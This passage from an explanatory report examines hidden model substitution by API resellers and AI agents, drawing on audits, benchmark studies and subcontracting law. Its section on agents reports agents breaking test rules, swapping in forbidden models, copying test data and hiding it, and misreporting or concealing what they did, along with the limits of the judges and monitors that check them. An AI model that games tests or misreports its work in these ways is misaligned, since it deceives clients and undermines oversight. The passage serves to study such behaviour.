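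The regulator can demand records that outsiders cannot, so its findings would be a useful check on Anthropic's account if it published them. The existence of the inquiry does little to confirm that account, because the regulator is asking whether user data reached Anthropic and might settle that without establishing how many answers customers got from Claude. Dellinger also suggests that the inquiry may have been timed as a diplomatic gesture, just before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

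The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) is dated 27 July, more than six weeks before Anthropic's report, so it is not the government's answer to that report. In it, a spokesperson responds to American threats of sanctions over distillation, says the accusations lack evidence, and argues that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson does not mention customers receiving another company's answers.

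The ministry rejected distillation charges again in September, but 林 dates the press report of that rebuttal to 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. In 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), a ministry rebuttal appears directly under a headline about Anthropic's report, although it was a response to US officials.

### Did Claude's answers raise anyone's benchmark scores?

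Nothing published so far shows that Claude answered benchmark questions for a Kimi model. Anthropic does not discuss benchmark scores in its account of the relaying. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, during the distillation campaign, and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. But Anthropic does not date the ten days of relayed requests or say which Kimi model the customers had asked for, so the overlap is not evidence that Claude answered any test questions.

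The method that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could have affected a benchmark by accident. Evaluators often run a model inside a coding scaffold, and DeepSeek would have had no simple way to tell their requests from a working programmer's. An evaluator who reached DeepSeek's endpoint through OpenCode in July might have been among the tagged users, and the resulting score would then have mixed the two models' work.

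Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish the weights of major models, so an evaluator can run a copy on a private machine, where the company cannot forward the questions to another model. A hosted endpoint that scored far above the same weights in the same scaffold would be a reason to investigate. Matching scores would suggest that the endpoint ran the named model during the test, but would not show what paying customers received at other times.

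### Resellers that deliver something else

Outsiders have more direct evidence about resellers, because they can buy the service and test it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the full audit behind the CISPA medical test mentioned earlier. It covers "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini through the reseller's own account, without documenting where requests go. Customers use them because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country.

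To find these services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of the projects called language models over the internet, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. Searching other public code for the addresses of those APIs led to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints.

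They *fingerprinted* each endpoint, which means inferring the model from patterns in its outputs. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, failed this identity check because their outputs most resembled those of a different model:

| Sold as | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A, E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
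| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Errors in the method are unlikely to explain all eleven. The researchers built six test endpoints, three genuine and three with a substituted model, and the fingerprinting wrongly flagged the genuine ones in 3% of trials. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But real services may be harder to classify than these test endpoints, and the closest match is not necessarily the model that was running.

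On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two supposed GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the named model on standard tests. The endpoints may instead have been running a stronger model missing from the reference list, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings, and GLM-4-9B was merely the nearest entry.

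In four of the table's eleven failures, the closest match was a stronger or newer model than the one on sale, so the failures don't all fit a pattern of cheap models replacing expensive ones. Some of these matches may be mistakes between closely related models. Others may have occurred because a reseller had stopped carrying an old model and answered with its successor. A newer model was still not necessarily a good deal for the customer, since Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

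### What the fall on medical questions means

In the audit's most striking result, Gemini-2.5-flash's MedQA score fell from 83.82% to about 37% on shadow endpoints. Fingerprinting identified all three shadow versions as Gemini-2.5-flash, so the fall is strong evidence that customers received a worse service but poor evidence that they received a different model.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. The three services also agreed with Google's answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. That suggests a shared supplier or a shared fault, though the scores cannot show which. A badly configured model can look like a weaker model, which matters a great deal when attributing the result, even if the difference would hardly matter to a hospital that relied on the answers.

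A benchmark can also fail to reveal a substitution. Service H sold a model as GPT-4o-mini that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested the real Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who checked the service with those questions would have seen nothing wrong. The gap was much wider on AIME, at 3.33% against 14.44%.

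These substitutions can also mislead safety researchers. In one test, researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the characters in each sentence, then rated how harmful the answers were. The official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90, while the shadow versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. A researcher who tested only a shadow version would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

The 187 papers do not necessarily contain wrong results. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the papers' experiments, and their identity findings apply only to the three services they tested, not to the other 14. The measurements cover September to December 2025, and a reseller can change models at any time. The team did not ask the resellers for an explanation, because a warning might have changed the services' behaviour.

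They note that poor performance shows that an endpoint differs from the official one, but not why, and that a fingerprint matching another model suggests which model is running but does not prove it. They call an endpoint with one model's name and another's fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but specify that the term does not imply intent. A reseller may have bought access from a supplier that made the switch.

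### Open foundations and announced switches

Cursor's Composer 2 is often mentioned alongside these cases. It was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot does not answer Composer users' requests. After users noticed the connection, Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said it was a mistake not to name Kimi in the launch announcement. Moonshot congratulated Cursor on its Kimi account and described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

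Two months before Anthropic's report, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) listed three companies' uses of Kimi. Besides Cursor, it named Thinking Machines, an American developer that used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, and DoorDash, a delivery company that gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Only DoorDash's arrangement is delegation, since Kimi does part of the job each time. DoorDash's chief technology officer described the arrangement publicly on social media, so anyone assessing the company's systems can ask which tasks go to Kimi.

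Some developers announce in advance that a product will switch between models. Anthropic, for example, said that a weaker model would answer some requests to Claude Fable 5. The average rate of switching that Anthropic gave was low, but the rate on a particular test could be very different. Fable 5 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity, so a set of hacking problems could trigger them far more often than ordinary use does. An evaluator who knows about the switch can record which model answered each problem and report each model's results separately.

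Disclosing that a product switches between models does not help users much if they cannot see when it switches. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it told people that a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a broken router had made GPT-5 seem much less capable for part of launch day. People who tried GPT-5 that day could not tell whether a poor answer came from the model they wanted to judge.

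Intermediaries can also disclose how they route requests. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter from their audit because it discloses where it sends requests, and Microsoft's Azure because it is a publicly documented channel for OpenAI's models. Disclosure does not guarantee that either serves a model at full quality, but it gives customers a specific claim to check and a company to hold accountable for it.

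### What does the law say about naming the wrong model?

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, already covers the basic case. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission presumes that express claims are material and does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

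A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and delivers a small open model would have difficulty under this test, because the customer asked for a specific model by name. The case is less clear for a chat app like Kimi, which shares its name with a family of models. The company could argue that using the name for the app didn't amount to a promise that a particular model would write every answer. That argument would be weaker if the customer were a programmer who had selected an exact version of Kimi from a list. A clear announcement, like the one for Fable 5, makes deception harder to prove because reasonable customers know what they are buying.

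In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. The Commission imposed no fine, but it found that Presto had not told investors that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the units Presto had installed. Presto later deployed its own technology and claimed that this technology eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help.

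In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They allege that he claimed AI was completing customers' purchases when contract workers were doing almost all of it by hand. The alleged deception would be much the same if a stronger model had done the work instead, since investors were paying for an ability that the company's own software did not have.

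Both cases rest on laws that protect investors, so a customer who got the wrong model would need a different legal basis. The Federal Trade Commission has taken up customers' complaints about overstated ability, including in its action against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. That case did not address which system did the work. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more relevant because it forbids traders to mislead consumers about a product's commercial origin, but it does not protect businesses, which buy much of the access to coding models.

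The developer of the hidden model might also want to sue. American trademark law recognises *reverse passing off*, in which a seller presents someone else's product as its own. But in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever created the ideas or content in them. A company in Anthropic's position would have to persuade a court that an answer generated on its servers is more like a product than a product's content. Anthropic has so far made a different argument, that the labs' practices probably conflict with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service.

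Enforcement against the resellers may fail before a court reaches any of these questions. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 services are run by individuals who do not clearly identify themselves. Only one service had a valid company registration in China, and four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

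## Do agents pass off other models' work on their own initiative?

In the cases described so far, a company decided which model would answer. An agent with a command line and internet access can also make that choice, by downloading a finished model or calling one through an endpoint. Researchers have caught agents doing both, sometimes against explicit instructions, but only a few times. They have much more evidence of agents breaking test rules in other ways and leaving things out of their final reports.

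Agents often delegate when the scaffold allows it. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, at an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12–13%. Heavy delegation did not improve results, so the paper attributes it to the models' preferences. The researchers could count every subagent, so these figures show how readily agents delegate, but not whether they would hide it.

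### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can train a *base model* to follow instructions, a job that AI companies normally give to expert teams. A base model has learned to predict text but is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further to produce an *instruction-tuned* model, the kind that people use. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks to train it for, a single H100 graphics processor and ten hours. The agent could search the web and choose its own data and methods. The researchers then scored the model it submitted.

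The rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the scoring code and training any model other than the one provided. They specifically forbade downloading an instruction-tuned version. Breaking that rule would have raised scores substantially, because the developers of the four base models had already published instruction-tuned versions, which averaged 51.1% on the benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, reached 23.2%, and the base models scored 7.5% without any training.

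Kimi K2.5 broke the rule once. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it submitted Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers had released. It wrote in its script that its attempts had produced garbage and that "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". The benchmark would have credited Kimi K2.5 with training that Qwen's developers had done. This is model substitution, as with the resellers, but done by an agent.

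Rank and colleagues report no other substitution from this later audit. Kimi K2.5 ran once on each of the 28 combinations of base model and benchmark, so it substituted a model in one of its 28 runs (3.6%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 18%, even if we treat the runs as independent.

Claude had done something similar during the benchmark's development. Given a simpler prompt, it downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. In response, the researchers rewrote the prompt and added an automated judge. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) suspect in *BAITBENCH* that the most specific rules in the final prompt were added to fix problems found in early trials. If so, Claude may have defeated the purpose of the test without breaking any rule it had been given.

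In another run, Claude noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B was good at function calling (writing correctly formed commands for other software). It then reread the instructions and concluded that it had to use the base model. The written restriction evidently mattered, because Claude cited it as the reason for changing course.

### A forbidden call after hours of failure

In the PostTrainBench case closest to delegation, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B-Base for creative writing. Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agents had a key to OpenAI's endpoint and were told to use it only for scoring. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models and switched to public datasets. Several rounds of training then produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it considered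 having an OpenAI model write 200 to 500 examples, and ran a script that called GPT-4o mini.

Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the text a model can take into account at one time. If so, the agent had access to the rule early in the run but not when it made the call. A log of its actions would look the same if it had remembered the rule and ignored it.

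Training the model this way was distillation, but PostTrainBench measures how well the agent can train a model, and GPT-4o mini did part of that job. In a different run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own training examples, including invented health questions with suitable answers. A fair test of the agent's ability could include those examples because the agent wrote them itself.

### What the judge could catch

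The judge, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex, examined the code from each run. Its instructions described the code as a student's work. It had to decide whether the student had trained on test data and whether the student had used a forbidden model. The agents being judged could download another model to inspect or test it, but could not train it or save it in the submission folder. If the judge detected cheating, the run received the base model's score.

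This penalty prevents a substituted model from improving the agent's track record. It also gives an agent caught cheating the same score as one that made no progress, so leaderboard readers cannot tell the two apart.

The judge's instructions did not cover calls like the one to GPT-4o mini. A script can request new training examples from another model without using test data or training any model other than the assigned one. Rank and colleagues describe this violation from the record of the agent's reasoning and actions. They warn that the judge may miss some violations and flag some runs that broke no rules, so their few cases do not show how often agents used other models.

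Agents copied test material far more often than they substituted a model. The audit produced 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of those flags in 84 runs.

Agents can also borrow ability less obviously, by using a model already trained for almost the same task. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, describes record-beating results that relied on such models. For SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the agent chose a model already trained on a larger version of the same dataset. The paper raises this as a concern about the integrity of the result. The agent found a suitable model, but the score is poor evidence that it could have trained one itself.

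### Do rules and safeguards stop it?

Prasad and colleagues reran PostTrainBench with Claude on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. None of four runs cheated under the original rules. When the researchers removed the four rules that banned specific shortcuts, four of five runs cheated, several of them by training on the test set. Those four scored between 70% and 99%, while the fifth scored 4.3%. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine runs and they differed in length and in the model being trained, but it suggests that an agent may treat an instruction to maximise a score as permission for anything not explicitly forbidden.

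The main BAITBENCH experiment was larger and gives less reason to think that rules work. Seven agents worked on prediction tasks containing a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on new data. Judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as cheating. Adding a warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. None of these shortcuts involved another model, so a ban on using other models could have a larger or smaller effect.

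In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether agents secretly use other models. They ask an agent to write a second agent that solves problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, using an assigned model and a limited budget. They identify three ways to cheat by using a different model: altering a request so that a stronger model answers it, using a leaked access key, and running an unauthorised model locally. As safeguards, they scan the code for forbidden connections, log permitted calls and have an auditing agent look for hidden calls.

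To check the auditor, the researchers withheld the key that the second agent needed to call its model. Agents broke the rules in seven of eight trials, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight. The seven include any kind of violation, so they do not show how often agents hid model calls. The researchers had also deliberately put the agents under pressure. When they instead told agents outright to find and exploit weaknesses in the test, the agents almost always refused. An agent's refusal to cheat on request is therefore little assurance that it will not cheat when it is stuck.

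### Rule-breaking in general

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured rule-breaking on a larger scale. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and offers a shortcut to the goal. An automated monitor reviewed the models' reasoning and actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

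| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, which gives each rate a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. That is enough precision to distinguish the highest rates from the lowest, but not to distinguish models with adjacent rates. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The rates also include failed attempts. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

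The common methods AISI lists were searching the web for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the test software for answers. Calling another model is not among them. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents under test at OpenAI in 2026 also shared work across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Rank and colleagues suggest there is one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score on PostTrainBench and the most flags. Their results give this idea little support, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

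### Do agents report what they did?

Asking an agent about its work may not reveal that it used a helper. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not reliable either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

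Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents disclose without being asked. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. They define *upward deception* as

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

where *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the agent's final report and *τ* is the full record of what it did. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition therefore holds when the report indicates success but the record shows failure. It does not require any intention to mislead.

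| What went wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answering without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
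| The agent had no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two download tasks, agents also made up the missing file and saved it without any hint that it was invented, in 22% and 45% of cases respectively. When researchers explicitly told three models to avoid guessing and report problems, the rate of concealment fell from 64–83% to a still high 25–50%.

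The task with the similar file most resembles undisclosed delegation, because the agent takes its answer from one source and lets the user believe it came from another. But Guo and colleagues measured concealed failures and unreported actions, and gave the agents no helper models. Their definition would also miss most successful delegation. If a hidden helper fixes a bug correctly, the report and the record both show success, so Φ is 1 for both. This would count as deception only if the user's goal included having the agent do the work itself.

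The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were impossible to complete as requested. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tests newer models on tasks they could complete. Besides the experiment on required and prohibited delegation described earlier, it includes 1,140 runs in which 12 models reviewed sets of files however they chose. The prompts asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

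Many of these agents chose to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. The researchers credited the main agent with whatever its subagents read, and did not check whether its report mentioned them. Their results show that agents misreport how much they read, but the study did not test whether agents also misreport who did the reading. The researchers collected both the subagents' records and the final reports, so they could compare the two without running the agents again. This would show how often agents disclose delegation, even where the subagents are copies of the same model.

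### Broken rules, omissions and intent to deceive

No study published by early December 2026 appears to directly measure how often agents call other models without disclosing it. The available cases need careful reading because an agent can break a rule openly or leave out important information without breaking any rule.

Kimi K2.5 broke a rule, but anyone who opened its script could see what it had done. Rank and colleagues quote the script but not the agent's closing message, so it is unclear whether a user who read only that message would have known. Gemini 3 Pro was more open about a different trick, telling the user in its final message that it had changed the configuration of the model it had trained so that the scoring script would format the questions differently.

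An agent that is allowed to use outside models breaks no rule by calling one, even if it doesn't mention that model in its report. The omission could have an innocent cause, such as a report template with no place to list the models used.

Intent is harder to establish. Claude Opus 4.6 once put test problems into its training data and renamed the functions without changing their contents. Rank and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to obscure the copying. It is some of the best evidence of concealment in their study, although it involves test data rather than a helper model. The agent might instead have treated the renamed problems as new ones, which would be bad practice but not concealment.

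An agent can also recognise a shortcut without believing that it is wrong. Prasad and colleagues examined the runs that both of their judges had classified as cheating and found that six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of these runs. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cheating runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Training can also lead a model to make false reports without any plan to deceive. OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

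The right remedy depends on the cause. If an agent has lost track of a rule, repeating the rule during a long task may be enough. If it didn't mention a helper because nobody asked, the client can require a list of every model used. Neither remedy would work against an agent that deliberately hides its helpers. Strong evidence of deliberate hiding would be a case where an agent recognises that the client wants the agent's own work, calls a helper anyway, and then removes the traces or denies the call. None of the cases Rank and colleagues describe includes all of these steps.

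## What do contracts do about hidden subcontractors, and does it carry over?

A client can use a contract to ban subcontracting or to require the vendor to name its subcontractors. Courts and government buyers have long dealt with human suppliers who pass work on, and their rules depend largely on why the client chose that supplier. These rules only partly carry over to AI agents, because many rely on subcontracting being slow enough to approve in advance and large enough to show up in the accounts.

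### When may a supplier pass the work on?

Lawyers use "agent" for a person or company that acts on a client's behalf and under the client's control, such as a broker selling a house. By default, an agent needs the client's authority to appoint a subagent. The client can give that authority implicitly, for example by hiring in a trade where everyone leaves routine steps to assistants. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the client for the subagent's conduct.

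Contracts for a piece of work have the opposite default. A builder who promises a wall can usually have another firm lay the bricks, unless the contract forbids it or the client has a substantial interest in the builder doing the work personally. In *Taylor v. Palmer* (1866), the Supreme Court of California contrasted painting a portrait, which takes a talent nobody can transfer, with digging down a sand hill, which any competent crew can do. In *British Waggon Co v Lea* (1880), an English court similarly held that a customer who had hired railway wagons had to accept repairs by a second company, because the work needed only ordinary workmen.

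A builder who passes work on to bricklayers is still liable for it. If the bricklayers do a bad job, the client can sue the builder, who can then try to recover the money from the bricklayers. Only the client can release the builder from the original promise.

The payments company's case from the first section can be argued either way. Fixing a bug that has a clear test is much like moving sand, since anyone's fix will do if it passes. But the company chose this agent for its trial record, which makes the purchase look more like commissioning a particular painter. In either case, any duty to the company falls on the vendor, not the agent, because American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A court would also have to decide whether calling a helper model is subcontracting or just using another tool.

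### How does the US government keep track of subcontractors?

US federal agencies have turned these principles into standard clauses. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.244-2 Subcontracts* (2020), a contractor sometimes needs written consent from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, before hiring a subcontractor. The request must name the subcontractor, describe the work and give the price. The regulation's *Subpart 44.2* requires officers to check that the contractor had a sound basis for its choice, and to take particular care if close ties between the two firms could raise the price. Consent does not relieve the contractor of responsibility for the work.

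Whether a government contractor needs consent to subcontract depends on how the government pays it. A contractor that bills for its costs or hours needs consent for subcontracts that are paid the same way and for large fixed-price ones, unless the government has already approved its purchasing system. A fixed-price contractor needs consent only for work the parties haven't yet priced, probably because it bears the cost of its own bad choices and the government has less need to supervise them.

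Most AI products would probably not be covered by the consent rules. The government's rewritten text of Part 44, published as *FAR Overhaul*, exempts contracts for commercial products and services, which would normally include software on general sale. The details may still change, since regulators proposed formal versions of this and 15 other parts in September 2026, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley.

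Other rules control who does the work after the contract is signed. Many agencies use *key personnel* clauses, which list important staff by name and require the contractor to give notice and a justification before replacing them. A losing bidder can also complain of a "bait and switch" to the Government Accountability Office, which will uphold the complaint if the winner offered named people it did not expect to provide and the agency relied on them in scoring the bid. A vendor that demonstrates its agent with a strong helper and then delivers it without one does much the same thing.

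When the government reserves a contract for small businesses, it limits how much the winner can pay subcontractors that would not themselves qualify. On a service contract, the limit is half of what the winner receives. A separate rule covers the *ostensible subcontractor*, a larger firm that performs the contract's "primary and vital" requirements while a small firm holds the contract. The government treats the two firms as a joint venture, which can disqualify the bid.

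The government also objects to paying a middleman who contributes nothing. *Limitations On Pass-Through Charges* (2009) requires bidders on covered contracts to state the cost of their own work and of each subcontractor's. Bidders that plan to subcontract more than 70% of the total cost must also explain what value they add. According to GovCWiki's *FAR 52.215-23*, a guide to the companion clause, a contractor that passes 70% after winning must report it. Under that clause, as it appears in Fermilab's *Prime Contract*, profit and overhead on a subcontractor's work are excessive if the contractor adds "no or negligible value".

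*52.215-23 Limitations on Pass-Through Charges* (2020) counts coordinating deliveries and checking quality as added value. By that standard, an agent that divides a job sensibly and tests what its helpers return would have a claim to its fee, but a script that forwards every request would not.

### What happened to 32,477 clothing orders

Even a clear duty to disclose subcontractors can fail on a large scale. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied clothing factories that passed brands' orders to other factories without telling the brands. The practice drew worldwide attention in April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were made there said they had not placed orders with any factory in the building.

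The data came from a company in Asia that matches clothing brands with factories. It kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. Brands generally allowed subcontracting but expected factories to tell them about it. In practice, factories did so only when the subcontractor was on the list. After the collapse, one division of the company began recording which orders went to unlisted factories. Of the 32,477 orders it recorded from 226 factories between October 2013 and May 2014, 36.4% had gone to unlisted subcontractors.

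Of the 226 factories, 128 never used an unlisted subcontractor, 26 used one for every order, and 72 used one for some orders. The rate of unlisted subcontracting was 48% in China and 54.5% in Vietnam, but only 0.15% in Bangladesh, perhaps because of the scrutiny that followed the disaster.

The best predictor of unauthorised subcontracting was the factory's previous order. If the factory had subcontracted that order without authorisation, the probability that it would do so again rose by 87%. An order priced 25% below the factory's usual level was 9% more likely to go to an unlisted subcontractor, while an order for a well-known brand was 22% less likely. Orders with long deadlines were also subcontracted this way more often. Caro and colleagues suggest that long deadlines are typical of basic garments, which small informal factories can make. They found no evidence that factories subcontracted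 unfamiliar products more often.

With these clues, a simple statistical model correctly classified more than 82% of orders not used to build it. It was 63% to 80% accurate in predicting whether factories with no recorded history would subcontract. Brands could therefore have anticipated much of the subcontracting, although the results cover one division of one company that mostly served lesser-known North American brands.

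The factories were surprisingly open with the matching company, which sent an employee to inspect the garments in every order. If a factory had sent the order elsewhere, it told the inspector where to go. Nobody penalised the factories for this or told them that the division was keeping a record. The brands did not receive the information. Caro and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Plambeck and Taylor, which found that heavier auditing can backfire when suppliers are able to hide, because they put their effort into hiding better.

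A buyer of AI agents could use some of the same clues, such as a vendor's past behaviour or a price too low for the model the vendor claims to run. The reasons for delegating probably differ, though. Caro and colleagues think factories subcontract largely because they have too many orders, whereas a coding agent benefits most from a helper when a task is too hard for it.

### Crowd workers who sold a model's work as their own

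People were passing off language models' work as their own before AI agents were in wide use. Researchers and companies hire *crowd workers* through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific to do small tasks, often because they want a human's answer. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and applied it to the 46 summaries they received. It classified 21 (46%) as machine-written at the ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a much stricter one.

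The sample was small, so even the stricter estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. Keystroke records gave the result some support, since five summaries had been typed without any pasting and the classifier labelled all five as human. The task was also unusually tempting to delegate, because summarising a medical paper is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to discourage language model use among 720 workers on Prolific. They estimated that 27.6% of workers used a model when nothing discouraged them, compared with 15.9% when the instructions directly asked them not to and showed the abstract as an image, which they could not copy. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whom the most reliable checks had identified as using a model admitted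 it.

The machine-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2% for the human ones. But the task came from an earlier experiment on how people lose information when they retell something, and the machine-written summaries were useless for that purpose. They also resembled each other more than the human summaries did.

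Later estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports on a five-minute survey about drones, run on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for suspected use of a language model, but they relied on signs such as repeated copying and pasting and could not confirm who had used one. The 8% does not show that model use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because the task and the detection method were both different. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident signs of a language model in up to 45% of one laboratory's submissions.

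Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A ban can reduce hidden help without producing the work the client wanted. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that it can also remove evidence, because researchers can no longer use pasting to identify who had help.

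Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a model. Most of those 44 removed the answers from their data, but six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

### Does a client with a guaranteed result need to care?

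A vendor could reply that the client is buying a result, and has little reason to ask who produced it if the vendor guarantees it and pays when it fails. Much of the law supports this argument, as the railway wagons case and the lighter rules for fixed-price contracts show. The argument works best for a single deliverable that the client can check completely on arrival. If the payments company needs one bug fixed and has a thorough test for it, a hidden helper's fix is as good as the agent's own.

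Most deliverables are harder to check. A fix can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that someone discovers a year later. The inspectors in the clothing study checked the garments in every order, including those made by unlisted subcontractors, but a brand can't learn from inspecting a shirt whether the building where it was made is safe.

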